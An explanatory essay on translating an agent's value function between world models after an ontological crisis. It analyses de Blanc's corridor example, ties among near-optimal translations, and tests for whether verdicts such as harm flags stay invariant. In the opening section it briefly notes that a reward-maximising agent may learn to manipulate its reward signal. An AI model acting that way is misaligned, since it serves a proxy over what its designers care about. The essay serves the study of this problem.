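# Whether ambiguity among near-optimal translations between models changes value-relevant judgments

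## What does it mean to translate values from one model of the world to another?

In computer science, an ontology is the set of states, objects or features in which a model describes the world. A value function assigns each state a number for how good it is. A value function defined on one set of states does not apply to a different set. When an agent replaces its old model with a more accurate one, its goals still refer to things that the new model may not contain, and better prediction does not solve this problem.

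*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent that uses a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning. A programmer could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which still apply when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising the signal on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

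That leaves translation. A translation is a learned map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The old value function U accepts only old states, so the map has to run from new to old: take a new state, translate it into the old model, apply U. The result, written U∘φ, is the transferred value function. De Blanc lets φ be uncertain, so that it returns a probability distribution over old states, and the transferred value of a new state s is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

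(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

Everything now hangs on where φ comes from.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried his method on a small world. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, and neither. The agent wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the other cells. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. Presumably it should still stand at the right end. De Blanc allows that the cell just before the end might also be acceptable, since the corridor is longer than expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

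He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves all structure. Four cells cannot be matched one-to-one with five, so we need a number to measure how close φ comes. That number is the fit loss, which a translation is trained to minimise.

To build it, de Blanc writes each model as a set of matrices. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, with one column per starting state. A matrix A holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new. He also fits a second map, from old states to new ones, and calls it φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The method is based on bisimulation, which means that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict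 a step to the right in the five-cell corridor, one can translate the current cell into the four-cell corridor, step right there, and translate the result back. The loss penalises the difference between this prediction and the direct one, and likewise for sensor readings.

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q stands in for a true distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

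It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows without limit as q gives less and less probability to something that p makes happen. For two matrices, D adds up the divergences column by column. The whole loss is then:

L(φ, φ⁻¹) = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper differs in its two sensor terms, which are φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. Neither product is defined. In the first, A₀φ has three rows, one for each sensor reading, but φ⁻¹ can only multiply a matrix with four. The version above follows de Blanc's description in the text, which says that A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

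If the agent steps right from the middle cell of the five-cell corridor, it is certain to land in cell 4. With de Blanc's fitted maps, the roundabout prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and gives cell 5 about 0.50. This step therefore adds log(1/0.36), about 1.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the loss. Even the best translation he found is a compromise, as it has to be when the corridors differ in length.

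In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter complained that the paper never justifies its choice of this measure, which is not symmetric, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ. The complaint has some merit. De Blanc puts the real model first and the simulated one second, so a translation that rules out a real event receives an infinite penalty, while one that hedges receives a moderate penalty. A different measure might well favour a different φ. Another commenter thought any specific algorithm highly premature, given how many hard philosophical problems the choice of ontology involves. De Blanc himself describes his method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

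To find φ he used hill-climbing, a search that starts from random values and keeps making changes that lower the loss until no small change helps. It ended in several different local optima. The best of ten runs produced this translation:

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Transferred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
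| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new middle cell becomes an almost even mixture of old cells 2 and 3, and the transferred goal is still the right end. De Blanc adds that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and otherwise almost always lands on a neighbour.

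The result agrees with intuition, but the corridor is an easy case. The sensor has a reading reserved for the right end, so a translation that maps the right end anywhere else predicts the wrong reading and has a higher loss. More importantly, De Blanc used only the best run to translate the value function and reported neither the other solutions nor their losses, so readers can't tell whether another translation with nearly the same loss would have sent the agent to a different cell.

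Current work on language models uses the same construction, with a probe in place of U. The probe is a linear readout of a concept, such as truthfulness, from a model's internal activations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations of different models on neutral text. They used these maps to apply one model's probe to another model, and the probe kept most of its performance.

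### Why several translations fit

Let L* be the lowest loss that any translation φ can reach when paired with its best φ⁻¹. The near-optimal set consists of every φ whose loss, with the same pairing, is at most L* + ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen by the analyst. Statisticians call the corresponding set of predictive models a Rashomon set. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put the usual tolerance at a drop in accuracy of perhaps 1 to 3 per cent. A local optimum belongs to the near-optimal set only if its loss is low enough, and many members are near an optimum rather than at one. The set also depends on the loss function. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train maps in both directions, much like φ and φ⁻¹, but add a penalty when the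 maps fail to undo each other. De Blanc's loss has no such term, and changing the penalty's weight can change which maps count as good.

The simplest reason for the set to contain more than one translation is exact symmetry. An automorphism is a relabelling of a model's states that leaves all its structure unchanged. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) defines it for decision problems as an isomorphism from the problem to itself. If the old model has an automorphism, applying it after φ and adjusting φ⁻¹ to match gives a second translation with exactly the same loss as φ, and no further data about the same two models will separate them. De Blanc's corridor avoids this ambiguity because its sensor distinguishes left from right and its actions keep their names. If the sensor reported only "end" or "not end", and a translation could swap the names of the two moves,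 a mirrored translation would fit equally well but put the goal at the opposite end.

*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall et al., 2020) gives the general form for such cases, in which states and actions change together. Its example is a pole balanced on a cart, where the correct response to a fall to the right mirrors the correct response to a fall to the left. The paper also requires a symmetry to leave rewards unchanged. The fit loss has no such requirement because it does not include U, so a relabelling can preserve every transition and sensor reading and still move the goal. Learned systems have the same problem. *Olaf-World* (2026) argues that when video models learn their own codes for actions, different contexts can reach the same training objective with the codes laid out in different coordinates, so a code inferred in one context may not mean the same action in another.

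Near-ties can occur without symmetry. De Blanc's printed matrices give a total loss of about 6.9 nats. Changing only the middle cell's mixture, from roughly 0.5/0.5 to 0.6/0.4 or 0.4/0.6, raises the loss by about 0.05 nats, less than 1 per cent. With ε at 0.1, every split between those two is in the near-optimal set, and a slightly different random start or stopping rule could have produced any of them. As Hsu and colleagues point out, ordinary machine learning generates near-ties all the time through random seeds, hyperparameter sweeps and automated search, usually without anyone trying to collect them.

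The remaining reason is missing data. De Blanc's loss counts every state equally, which is possible when both models are small enough to write down. A map trained on examples is fitted only to what the examples contain. If the agent had never visited some stretch of the corridor, a loss computed from its experience would be the same wherever φ sent those cells. In the language-model case, Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral sentences but applied the probes to concept texts. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in activations on held-out neutral text, and 13 to 47 per cent on the concept texts. A poor fit does not by itself show that the data left the map undetermined. Their method, ridge regression, returns a unique map, but only because it penalises large coefficients, and the penalty determines the map wherever the neutral text hardly varies.

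One could try to remove the ambiguity by making value part of the fit. Standard work on simplifying decision problems does something like this. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses probabilistic maps in both directions, again of the same form as φ and φ⁻¹. It measures the distance between two situations by the difference in their rewards plus a discounted difference in where they lead, so situations with different rewards cannot count as equivalent. But this method starts from a detailed model whose rewards are known. In an ontological crisis, the rewards exist only in the old model, and the task is to find their counterpart in the new one.

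The problem remains even when both models predict equally well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a point W. V. Quine made popular, that models can agree on every testable prediction and still differ radically in their internal structure. They then prove conditions under which a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in another, provided the models agree about the observations and each fully accounts for how the observations depend on one another. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets these conditions, since every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature and the chunks are otherwise independent. The result therefore offers assurance that the agent's temperature goal can be translated, but not that a goal about individual atoms can be.

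### What the ambiguity does to a judgment

Ambiguity among near-optimal translations matters only if it changes the judgment, or verdict, that someone wants to draw from the transferred values, such as "A is better than B", "this is harmful" or "take this action". A verdict is invariant if it is the same under every translation in the near-optimal set, and the ambiguity is then harmless for that verdict. If two translations in the set give different verdicts, the ambiguity is decision-relevant, and reporting only the best fit makes the verdict depend on an arbitrary choice.

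Whether ambiguity about the middle cell affects the agent's choices depends on its goal. With de Blanc's goal, old cells 2 and 3 are both worth nothing, so the middle cell's value is 0 under every near-optimal split and the agent should still go to the right end. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in old cell 3, the middle cell's value would range from 0.4 to 0.6 across the same near-optimal splits, so some would make it better than an even chance of reaching the goal and others would make it worse.

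The proposed test for whether ambiguity among near-optimal translations changes the judgments people care about is to work out the verdict under every near-optimal translation and compare the results. No published study appears to have run the full test on values translated between AI systems. The closest earlier work is in statistics, where *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studied one conclusion, how much a prediction relies on a given variable, across an entire set of well-performing models.

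## How is the test carried out, step by step?

The test has six steps.

1. Fix the verdict. Write down the cases to judge, the old value function U, and the rule that turns scores into a verdict, including any threshold and the treatment of ties.
2. Fix the fit loss and the tolerance ε.
3. Build the near-optimal set, or as large and varied a part of it as the available methods can reach.
4. For each translation φ in the set, compute the transferred value U∘φ of every case.
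5. Apply the rule from step 1, which gives one verdict per case per translation.
6. Report the share of cases whose verdict is the same under every translation, and the range of scores for each case. Where verdicts conflict, give two translations that disagree, with their losses.

The order of the steps matters because an analyst who has already seen the scores can move a threshold until the disagreement disappears. Statisticians know this problem from multiverse analysis, which re-estimates one quantity under all reasonable models. As *Visualizing vastness* describes it, the analyst starts from a target, such as the effect of gender on wages, and only then runs the models. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* explains the risk of choosing the target later, which is that researchers face several defensible options at many points in an analysis,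 and different combinations can give different results from the same data.

Step 5 is included because disagreement about a score may not affect the decision. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) study a similar link, tracing how disagreement among equally accurate classifiers affects which cases are sent to a human expert.

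### The corridor and its mirror image

The calculations below are not de Blanc's, but they apply his fit loss to his two corridors.

Reflect both corridors, so that new cell 1 trades places with new cell 5, old cell 1 with old cell 4, and so on. Then swap the names of the left and right moves, and of the left-end and right-end sensor readings. Each corridor is now exactly what it was before, but the translation between them has changed:

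φ′(t | s) = φ(5 − t | 6 − s)

The mirrored translation differs from the printed one only in the middle cell. Both send the ends to the ends, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. The printed translation splits the middle cell 0.503/0.496 between old cells 2 and 3, and the mirrored one swaps those weights. If φ⁻¹ is mirrored too, every term of the printed translation's loss reappears in the mirrored translation's loss. For instance, the penalty for a step right from new cell 2 becomes the penalty for a step left from new cell 4. The two translations therefore have the same loss, and the two models give no reason to prefer either.

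This reflection leaves the right end on the right because it reverses both corridors together. Reversing only one would ruin the fit, but only because the two models share labels. De Blanc assumes that both models use the same sensor readings and the same moves, and he leaves replaced sensors or motors to future work. Suppose the agent has a new body whose two moves and two end readings have unfamiliar names. The translation must now also match up the names, and it can match them either way round. Reversing the new corridor alone then gives a third translation with the same loss, under which new cell 5 is the old left end.

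*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* proves a result of this kind for a different matching problem.

The 2026 paper's method matches the internal representations of two models without paired examples, by searching for a matching that preserves the distances between points. Under the paper's assumptions, the best matchings are exactly those that preserve all the structure, and there is only one if the representations have no symmetry. An unlabeled corridor has a symmetry, so two matchings tie for best.

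To see how these translations affect a verdict about harm, suppose that standing in old cell 2 is harmful. A new cell's transferred harm score is the probability that φ assigns to old cell 2, and a monitor flags the new cell if that score reaches a threshold.

| Verdict | Printed | Mirrored | Reversed | If the models share labels | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to stand, if the goal is the right end | Cell 5 | Cell 5 | Cell 1 | Same | Flips |
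| Where to stand, if the goal is either end | Cell 1 or 5 | Cell 1 or 5 | Cell 1 or 5 | Same | Same |
| Is the middle cell harmful, with a flag at 0.5 or above? | Yes (0.503) | No (0.496) | Yes (0.503) | Flips | Flips |
| Is the middle cell harmful, with a flag at 0.2 or above? | Yes (0.503) | Yes (0.496) | Yes (0.503) | Same | Same |

With shared labels, only the printed and mirrored translations count, and the goal of standing at the right end passes. The flag at 0.5 fails because of a difference of 0.007 that has nothing to do with the corridors. The flag at 0.2 seems safe.

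### A wider search

Two more translations show that it is not safe. Five new cells have to fit into four old ones, so the printed translation splits the middle new cell between two old cells. A translation could just as well split new cell 4. It would send new cells 1, 2 and 3 to old cells 1, 2 and 3 respectively, send new cell 5 to old cell 4, and divide new cell 4 equally between old cells 3 and 4. Its φ⁻¹ would send old cells 1 and 2 to new cells 1 and 2 respectively. Old cell 3 would go to new cell 3 with probability 0.71 and to new cell 4 with probability 0.29. Old cell 4 would go to new cell 5 with probability 0.71 and to new cell 4 with probability 0.29.

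The loss of this pair is 6.79 nats. The printed pair has a loss of about 6.9, but refitting φ⁻¹ lowers it to 6.79 too. The totals match because splitting cell 4 adds 1.04 nats to the loss on sensor predictions and removes 1.04 nats from the loss on moves. The sensor loss rises mostly because the translation gives some probability to seeing the right end from there. The move loss falls partly because a step right from either old cell 3 or old cell 4 ends in old cell 4, so the split doesn't make that prediction worse. The tie is exact because the best achievable loss is the same function of v in both arrangements, where v is the share that goes to one of the two old cells. By reflection, splitting new cell 2 between old cells 1 and 2 ties too.

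| Translation | Harm score of the middle cell | Right-end value of cell 4 | Right-end value of cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 0.503 | 0 | 1 |
| Mirrored | 0.496 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 4 split | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cell 2 split | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the split is at cell 4, the middle cell goes entirely to old cell 3 and its harm score is 0, so the monitor no longer flags it, even at 0.2. The right-end goal is unchanged, since cell 5 still has the highest value under all four translations. These translations may be among the local optima that de Blanc found but did not describe.

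### Harmless for which verdict?

Whether a set of translations is harmless depends on the value function and the verdict, and these four translations are harmless for one verdict but not for another. Changing the goal from "right end" to "either end" was enough to make the reversed translation harmless. Lowering the flag from 0.5 to 0.2 was also enough when the set contained only the printed and mirrored translations.

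Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same point about learning a reward function from data. Many reward functions can explain the same human choices. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the output that someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity does no harm if, for the true reward R\* and any learned reward R′,

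f(R′) = f(R\*) ⟹ g(R′) = g(R\*)

The test considers translations in the near-optimal set, whereas Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that produce the same data. If V(φ) is the verdict computed from U∘φ, the verdict is invariant when V(φ) = V(φ′) for every φ and φ′ in the set. Skalse and colleagues also compare learned rewards with a true one, but the test compares translations only with each other.

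They also prove that anything computed from an object inherits its invariances. If all translations give the same scores, they must give the same ranking of cases, and if they give the same ranking, they must give the same choice. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, with the goal of standing in old cell 3, the printed translation gives the middle cell a score of 0.496 and the mirrored one gives it 0.503, but under both it ranks below cell 4 and above the rest.

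The ranking can also vary while the choice stays the same. With the right end as the goal, the printed translation gives cells 3 and 4 both a value of 0, while the cell 4 split ranks cell 4 higher. The agent goes to cell 5 either way. But if cell 5 were blocked, the agent would need the rest of the ranking, and the translations differ on whether cell 4 is better than cell 3. Step 1 must therefore specify whether the verdict is the best option or a full ordering.

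### Counting the conflicts

A real application would involve many cases, so the analyst needs a way to summarize the results. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines two measures for classifiers that are almost equally accurate, and both can also be used for translations. Let φ₀ be the translation in use, n the number of cases, and V(φ, i) the verdict on case i under φ. The bracket [V(φ, i) ≠ V(φ₀, i)] equals 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree.

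Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one translation in the set reverses the verdict:

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max_φ [V(φ, i) ≠ V(φ₀, i)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that would change if the analyst replaced φ₀ with one other translation:

discrepancy = max_φ (1/n) · Σᵢ [V(φ, i) ≠ V(φ₀, i)]

Ambiguity is the share of cases whose judgment is reversed by at least one of the near-optimal translations. Discrepancy is the largest share reversed by any single translation, so it can never exceed ambiguity. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and four equally accurate classifiers. Any two classifiers differ on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity is 100 per cent because the prediction for every point changes under at least one switch of classifier.

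The corridor shows the same gap between ambiguity and discrepancy. Suppose that harm occurs at either wall, in old cells 1 and 4, and that the monitor flags scores of 0.2 or above. The printed translation flags new cells 1 and 5. Splitting cell 2 or cell 4 adds a flag on the cell that is split. The flag can therefore change on two of the five cells, so the ambiguity is 40 per cent, but no single swap changes more than one cell, so the discrepancy is 20 per cent.

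Discrepancy also depends on the starting point. An analyst who began with the cell 4 split and moved to the cell 2 split would change both cells at once, for a discrepancy of 40 per cent. Ambiguity doesn't have this problem. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) counts a case as ambiguous if any two models in the set disagree about it, with no baseline. When φ₀ is in the set, this definition agrees with the one that uses φ₀ as the baseline, because if two translations give different verdicts, at least one of them must differ from φ₀.

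A percentage is little help to someone whose own case is in dispute. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that providers of high-risk systems should also measure how much models conflict over each individual, and make the results available to the organisations that use the system. Step 6 therefore includes reporting the disagreeing pair in each unstable case, so that a reader can inspect the two translations and perhaps find a reason to reject one. How often translations conflict over a case is also worth reporting, but the figure depends on how the analyst sampled them. Even one translation within the tolerance that gives a different verdict makes the verdict non-invariant.

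### Why agreement in a search means only "none found"

If two translations give conflicting verdicts, the verdict is not invariant. Agreement within a sample of translations proves much less. The flag at 0.2, for example, passed with two translations but failed with four. Adding translations can only raise the ambiguity or leave it unchanged, a property that *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) calls set monotonicity. The ambiguity of any sample is therefore a lower bound on the ambiguity of the whole set.

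In most applications, only a sample of the near-optimal models is available. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) says that listing the full set is generally intractable, and that sampling scales better but is incomplete. Sampling can miss many conflicts. On data about rearrests, Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 linear classifiers by varying the penalties in a standard method, and found an ambiguity of 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent. They then used a method built to find conflicts to search all linear classifiers within 1 per cent of the best error rate. Ambiguity rose to 44 per cent and discrepancy to 17 per cent. They conclude that an ad hoc search can detect conflicts but should not be used to certify that there are none. Frohnapfel and colleagues are more favourable to simple retraining, which they think can be enough to find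 individuals with conflicting predictions. The two views are compatible, because finding some conflicts is easier than ruling out any others.

To claim invariance, the analyst has to turn the search round. Marx and colleagues take each case in turn and look for the most accurate classifier that reverses its prediction. The counterpart for translations is the lowest loss at which the verdict on case i can change:

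c(i) = min { L(φ) : V(φ, i) ≠ V(φ₀, i) }

Here L(φ) is the loss of φ with its best φ⁻¹. The verdict on case i is invariant if c(i) is greater than L\* + ε. Any conflicting translation that a search finds gives an upper bound on c(i), which can show that the verdict is unstable. Showing invariance requires a lower bound, which takes a mathematical argument or a solver that can prove how low the loss could go. Without a lower bound, the analyst should report "none found", along with the number of translations, how they were obtained, and ε. The same entry applies to the corridor's right-end goal, which has held under four translations but has not been proved invariant.

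### The same idea in statistics

Multiple imputation, a popular method for handling missing data, also runs the final analysis on many versions of an uncertain input. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, explain how it works. If some patients have no recorded blood pressure, the analyst fills each gap with a plausible value drawn at random from a model of the recorded data. Repeating this M times produces M complete datasets. The analyst runs the planned analysis on each and pools the results by Rubin's rules:

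θ̄ = (1/M) · Σᵢ θ⁽ⁱ⁾

Var(θ̄) = W + (1 + 1/M) · B

θ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the estimate from dataset i, W is the average variance that the separate analyses report, and B is the variance of the estimates across datasets. With only one completed dataset, there is no way to compute B. *Missing data in ecology* notes that the resulting standard errors tend to be too small, whichever method fills the gaps. Reporting a transferred value from the best translation alone makes the same mistake.

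For the middle cell's harm score, the rules give an average of 0.50 across the four translations. B is 0.167, and W is 0 because each translation gives an exact score. The pooled variance is 0.21, so the standard deviation is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average alone would be misleading because scores of 0.503 and 0.496 average to about 0.5, as do scores of 0 and 1.

Imputed values come from a probability model, so likelier values appear more often and their average is meaningful. The model gives no such probabilities for the translations in a near-optimal set. The four translations here were chosen to illustrate a point rather than sampled at random, so the 0.46 describes only those four and is not a measure of confidence.

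Austin and colleagues stress that in multiple imputation, the model used to fill in missing values must include every variable in the final analysis, because leaving one out usually biases the result. The corresponding precaution here is to fit translations on data that covers the features U depends on.

Record linkage is more closely related, because its uncertain input is itself a mapping. It matches records in different files that refer to the same person or event when no reliable identifier connects them. *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation* (2018) applies it to human rights violations by drawing many plausible matchings, estimating the total number of violations under each, and averaging the estimates. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025) also generates multiple plausible linked files, and notes that analysts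 often ignore the uncertainty in the links.

*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes an alternative in which the final analysis helps to choose the links. For example, two records are more likely to be matched if together they fit the expected relationship between age and income. This can improve the matching when there is real outcome data to learn from. Value transfer has no such data, and choosing translations by their verdicts would remove the disagreement that the test is meant to find.

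Database theory has a rule that treats disagreement as strictly as the test does. A schema mapping relates one database layout to another, and often several target databases satisfy it. *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (2009) defines the certain answers to a query as those that appear in the results for all of these databases. For harm in old cell 2 with a flag at 0.2, the corresponding query is "which cells are harmful?". The printed, mirrored and cell 2 split translations return new cells 2 and 3, but the cell 4 split returns only cell 2, so cell 2 is the only certain answer. All four translations agree that cells 1, 4 and 5 are harmless, so only cell 3 is in dispute.

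## When must all good translations give the same verdict?

A claim that all good translations give the same verdict requires a proof. The simplest proofs cover translations that tie exactly because of a symmetry. For translations that only nearly tie, a guarantee requires a limit on how far apart they can be.

### Exact ties

CycleGAN learns to translate one kind of image into another without paired examples. For instance, it could learn from MR scans of some patients and CT scans of others. It trains a map φ from one collection to the other, and a second map back. The loss is low if each map's outputs have the same distribution as real images of the target kind, and if translating an image there and back recovers the original.

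Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, worked out which translations make this loss zero. The answer depends on automorphisms, which here are one-to-one rearrangements of a collection that leave the probability of every event unchanged. As with de Blanc's loss, if a translation φ has zero loss, then applying an automorphism α of the target collection after it gives another zero-loss translation, α∘φ, provided that the map back also undoes α.

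The automorphisms act freely and transitively on the exact translations, which are those with zero loss. "Freely" means that every automorphism, except the one that changes nothing, turns each exact translation into a different one. "Transitively" means that for any two exact translations φ and φ′, some automorphism turns φ into φ′. That automorphism is φ′∘φ⁻¹. There are therefore as many exact translations as automorphisms, and composing one exact translation with each automorphism gives all of them.

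A theorem by Moriakov and colleagues, who did not study value functions, implies a condition on U if the starting collection stands for the new model and the target collection for the old. The orbit of an old state is the set of old states that automorphisms can map it to. U∘φ is the same for every exact translation φ if and only if U is constant on every orbit.

The proof is short. If U is constant on orbits, then U(α(φ(s))) = U(φ(s)) for every new state s and every automorphism α. If it is not, some α moves an old state t to a state with a different value. An exact φ reaches every old state, so some new state s translates to t, and φ and α∘φ give s different values. (With continuous states, the condition ignores differences that have probability zero.)

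Real networks find these unwanted solutions. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into itself. The natural solution is to leave every image unchanged, but the network permuted the digits, for example by swapping 2s and 6s. They suggest that if a network separates which digit an image shows from the handwriting style, any permutation of the ten digits is an automorphism, which would give 10! (3,628,800) automorphisms. Strictly, this also requires the digits to be equally common, which is only roughly true of MNIST. Swapping 2 and 6 preserves the verdict "this digit is even" but reverses the verdict "this digit is greater than 4".

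The problem is worse for continuous data. Any two regions with equal probability can be swapped, so a continuous distribution has infinitely many automorphisms. If U is higher in one region than in another, some automorphism swaps equally likely parts of the two. So if the loss depends only on probabilities and round trips, a value function must be constant almost everywhere to satisfy the orbit condition. These swaps can be very jagged, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that a network's architecture strongly influences which symmetries it learns. But they also show that smooth automorphisms exist if a suitable generative model can produce the images from Gaussian noise, since rotating the noise changes the images without changing their distribution.

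A useful guarantee therefore needs a loss that constrains translations more tightly. De Blanc's loss includes moves and sensor readings, which rule out most rearrangements of a corridor. Another option is to require every translation to preserve some feature E of the states. Then only automorphisms with E∘α = E remain, and any value that depends on E alone satisfies the orbit condition.

### One verdict needs less than the whole value function

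A single verdict can be invariant even if U is not constant on orbits. Suppose the old and new corridors both have five cells, and the names of the moves and end readings do not match. Two exact matchings are possible, one that keeps the order of the cells and one that reverses it. Let the old values, from left to right, be 3, 2, 0, 5 and 6.

| New cells compared | Scores with order kept | Scores with order reversed | Verdict |
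|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 6 and 5 | Cell 1 is better under both |
| 1 and 3 | 3 and 0 | 6 and 0 | Cell 1 is better under both |
| 1 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 6 and 2 | Flips |
| 1 and 5 | 3 and 6 | 6 and 3 | Flips |

Only the middle cell has a fixed score, yet two of the comparisons are invariant. In general, "A is better than B" is invariant if, for every automorphism α,

U(α(φ(A))) > U(α(φ(B)))

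Cell 1 can score as low as 3 and cell 2 as high as 5, but never under the same translation, because the same α appears on both sides. An analyst who looked only at the range of scores for each cell would report a conflict that does not exist. For a harm flag with a fixed threshold, the condition is that the whole orbit lies on one side of the threshold.

These results require an exact match between the models. De Blanc's corridors of four and five cells do not match exactly, and several translations between them tied even though no automorphism connects those translations. For the scores to agree in such cases, U must still be constant on orbits, at least on old states that some new state translates to with certainty, but this condition no longer guarantees agreement.

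Approximate solutions also have symmetric partners. CycleGAN's designers proposed an optional identity term, which penalises a translation for changing an image at all. Let w be the weight on this term and let C be the most that α stretches any distance. The bound that Moriakov and colleagues prove is then, in the present notation,

L(α∘φ) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(φ) + 2w · (average distance that α moves an image)

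A left-right flip doesn't stretch anything, so C is 1. If w is 0 and the flip is an exact symmetry of the images, the flipped translation fits exactly as well as the original.

They tested this on brain scans by training CycleGANs to translate between two types of MR image and then flipping the output. With w at 0, the flip raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But in one direction, the similarity to the patient's true scan, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, an almost sevenfold increase in squared error. An exact symmetry would have left the loss at 0.83, so either the scans are slightly asymmetric or the trained networks that estimate the loss have a slight left-right bias. The flipped translation would count as near-optimal with an ε of 0.2 but not with an ε of 0.1. The two translations would show a tumour at the same size but on opposite sides of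 the brain.

Raising w to 10 clearly separated the two translations, with losses of 0.46 and 2.31, but the unflipped translation became only slightly more accurate, at 24.6 decibels. The identity term also requires both kinds of image to have the same format, so that one can subtract an image from its translation. This is generally impossible for two models with different ontologies.

### How large a margin makes a preference safe?

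When translations differ only slightly, a large enough difference in value guarantees a verdict. Suppose that there is a distance between old states, that any two translations in the near-optimal set send each new state to old states at most δ apart, and that U changes by at most K per unit of distance. Let m be the margin by which A beats B under one translation φ:

m = U(φ(A)) − U(φ(B))

If m is greater than 2Kδ, A beats B under every translation in the set. To see why, let φ′ be any other translation in the set:

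U(φ′(A)) ≥ U(φ(A)) − Kδ and U(φ′(B)) ≤ U(φ(B)) + Kδ

U(φ′(A)) − U(φ′(B)) ≥ m − 2Kδ > 0

For example, suppose U runs from 0 to 100, K is 5 points per unit, and δ is 2 units. The required margin is 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 points. If A scores 70 and B scores 45, the margin is 25, so A must stay at least 5 points ahead under every other translation. If B scores 60, the margin is 10, which is too small for the bound to guarantee the preference. The preference might still be invariant, because the worst case requires the other translation to lower A and raise B by the full amount. An error that shifts both scores in the same direction changes the margin much less.

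A harm flag compares one score with a fixed threshold, so a gap of more than Kδ between the score and the threshold is enough. When comparing A and B, only their translations matter, so if the translations differ by at most δ_A at A and δ_B at B, the required margin is K(δ_A + δ_B). With differences of 0.5 at A and 2 at B, the margin in the example falls from 20 to 12.5.

Translations that return probabilities need a distance between distributions, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. K is then the difference between the highest and lowest values of U. In de Blanc's corridor, varying the middle cell's split from 0.6/0.4 to 0.4/0.6 gives a δ of 0.2. K is 1 for his goal, so any margin above 0.4 is safe, and the right end beats every other cell by 1. Adding the translations that split cell 2 or cell 4 raises δ to 1, because they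 send the middle cell to different old cells. The margin would then have to exceed 2, which is impossible with values between 0 and 1, even though the right end wins under all of these translations.

The hard part is finding δ. The tolerance ε limits the loss of a translation, and two translations with almost equal losses can be far apart. To get from one to the other, the analyst needs to know how quickly the loss rises away from the best translation. If it rises by at least c·d² at distance d, then every near-optimal translation is within √(ε/c) of the best one, and any two are within

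δ = 2√(ε/c)

If c is 1 and ε is 0.01, δ is 0.2. Since δ is proportional to the square root of ε, halving δ requires dividing the tolerance ε by four.

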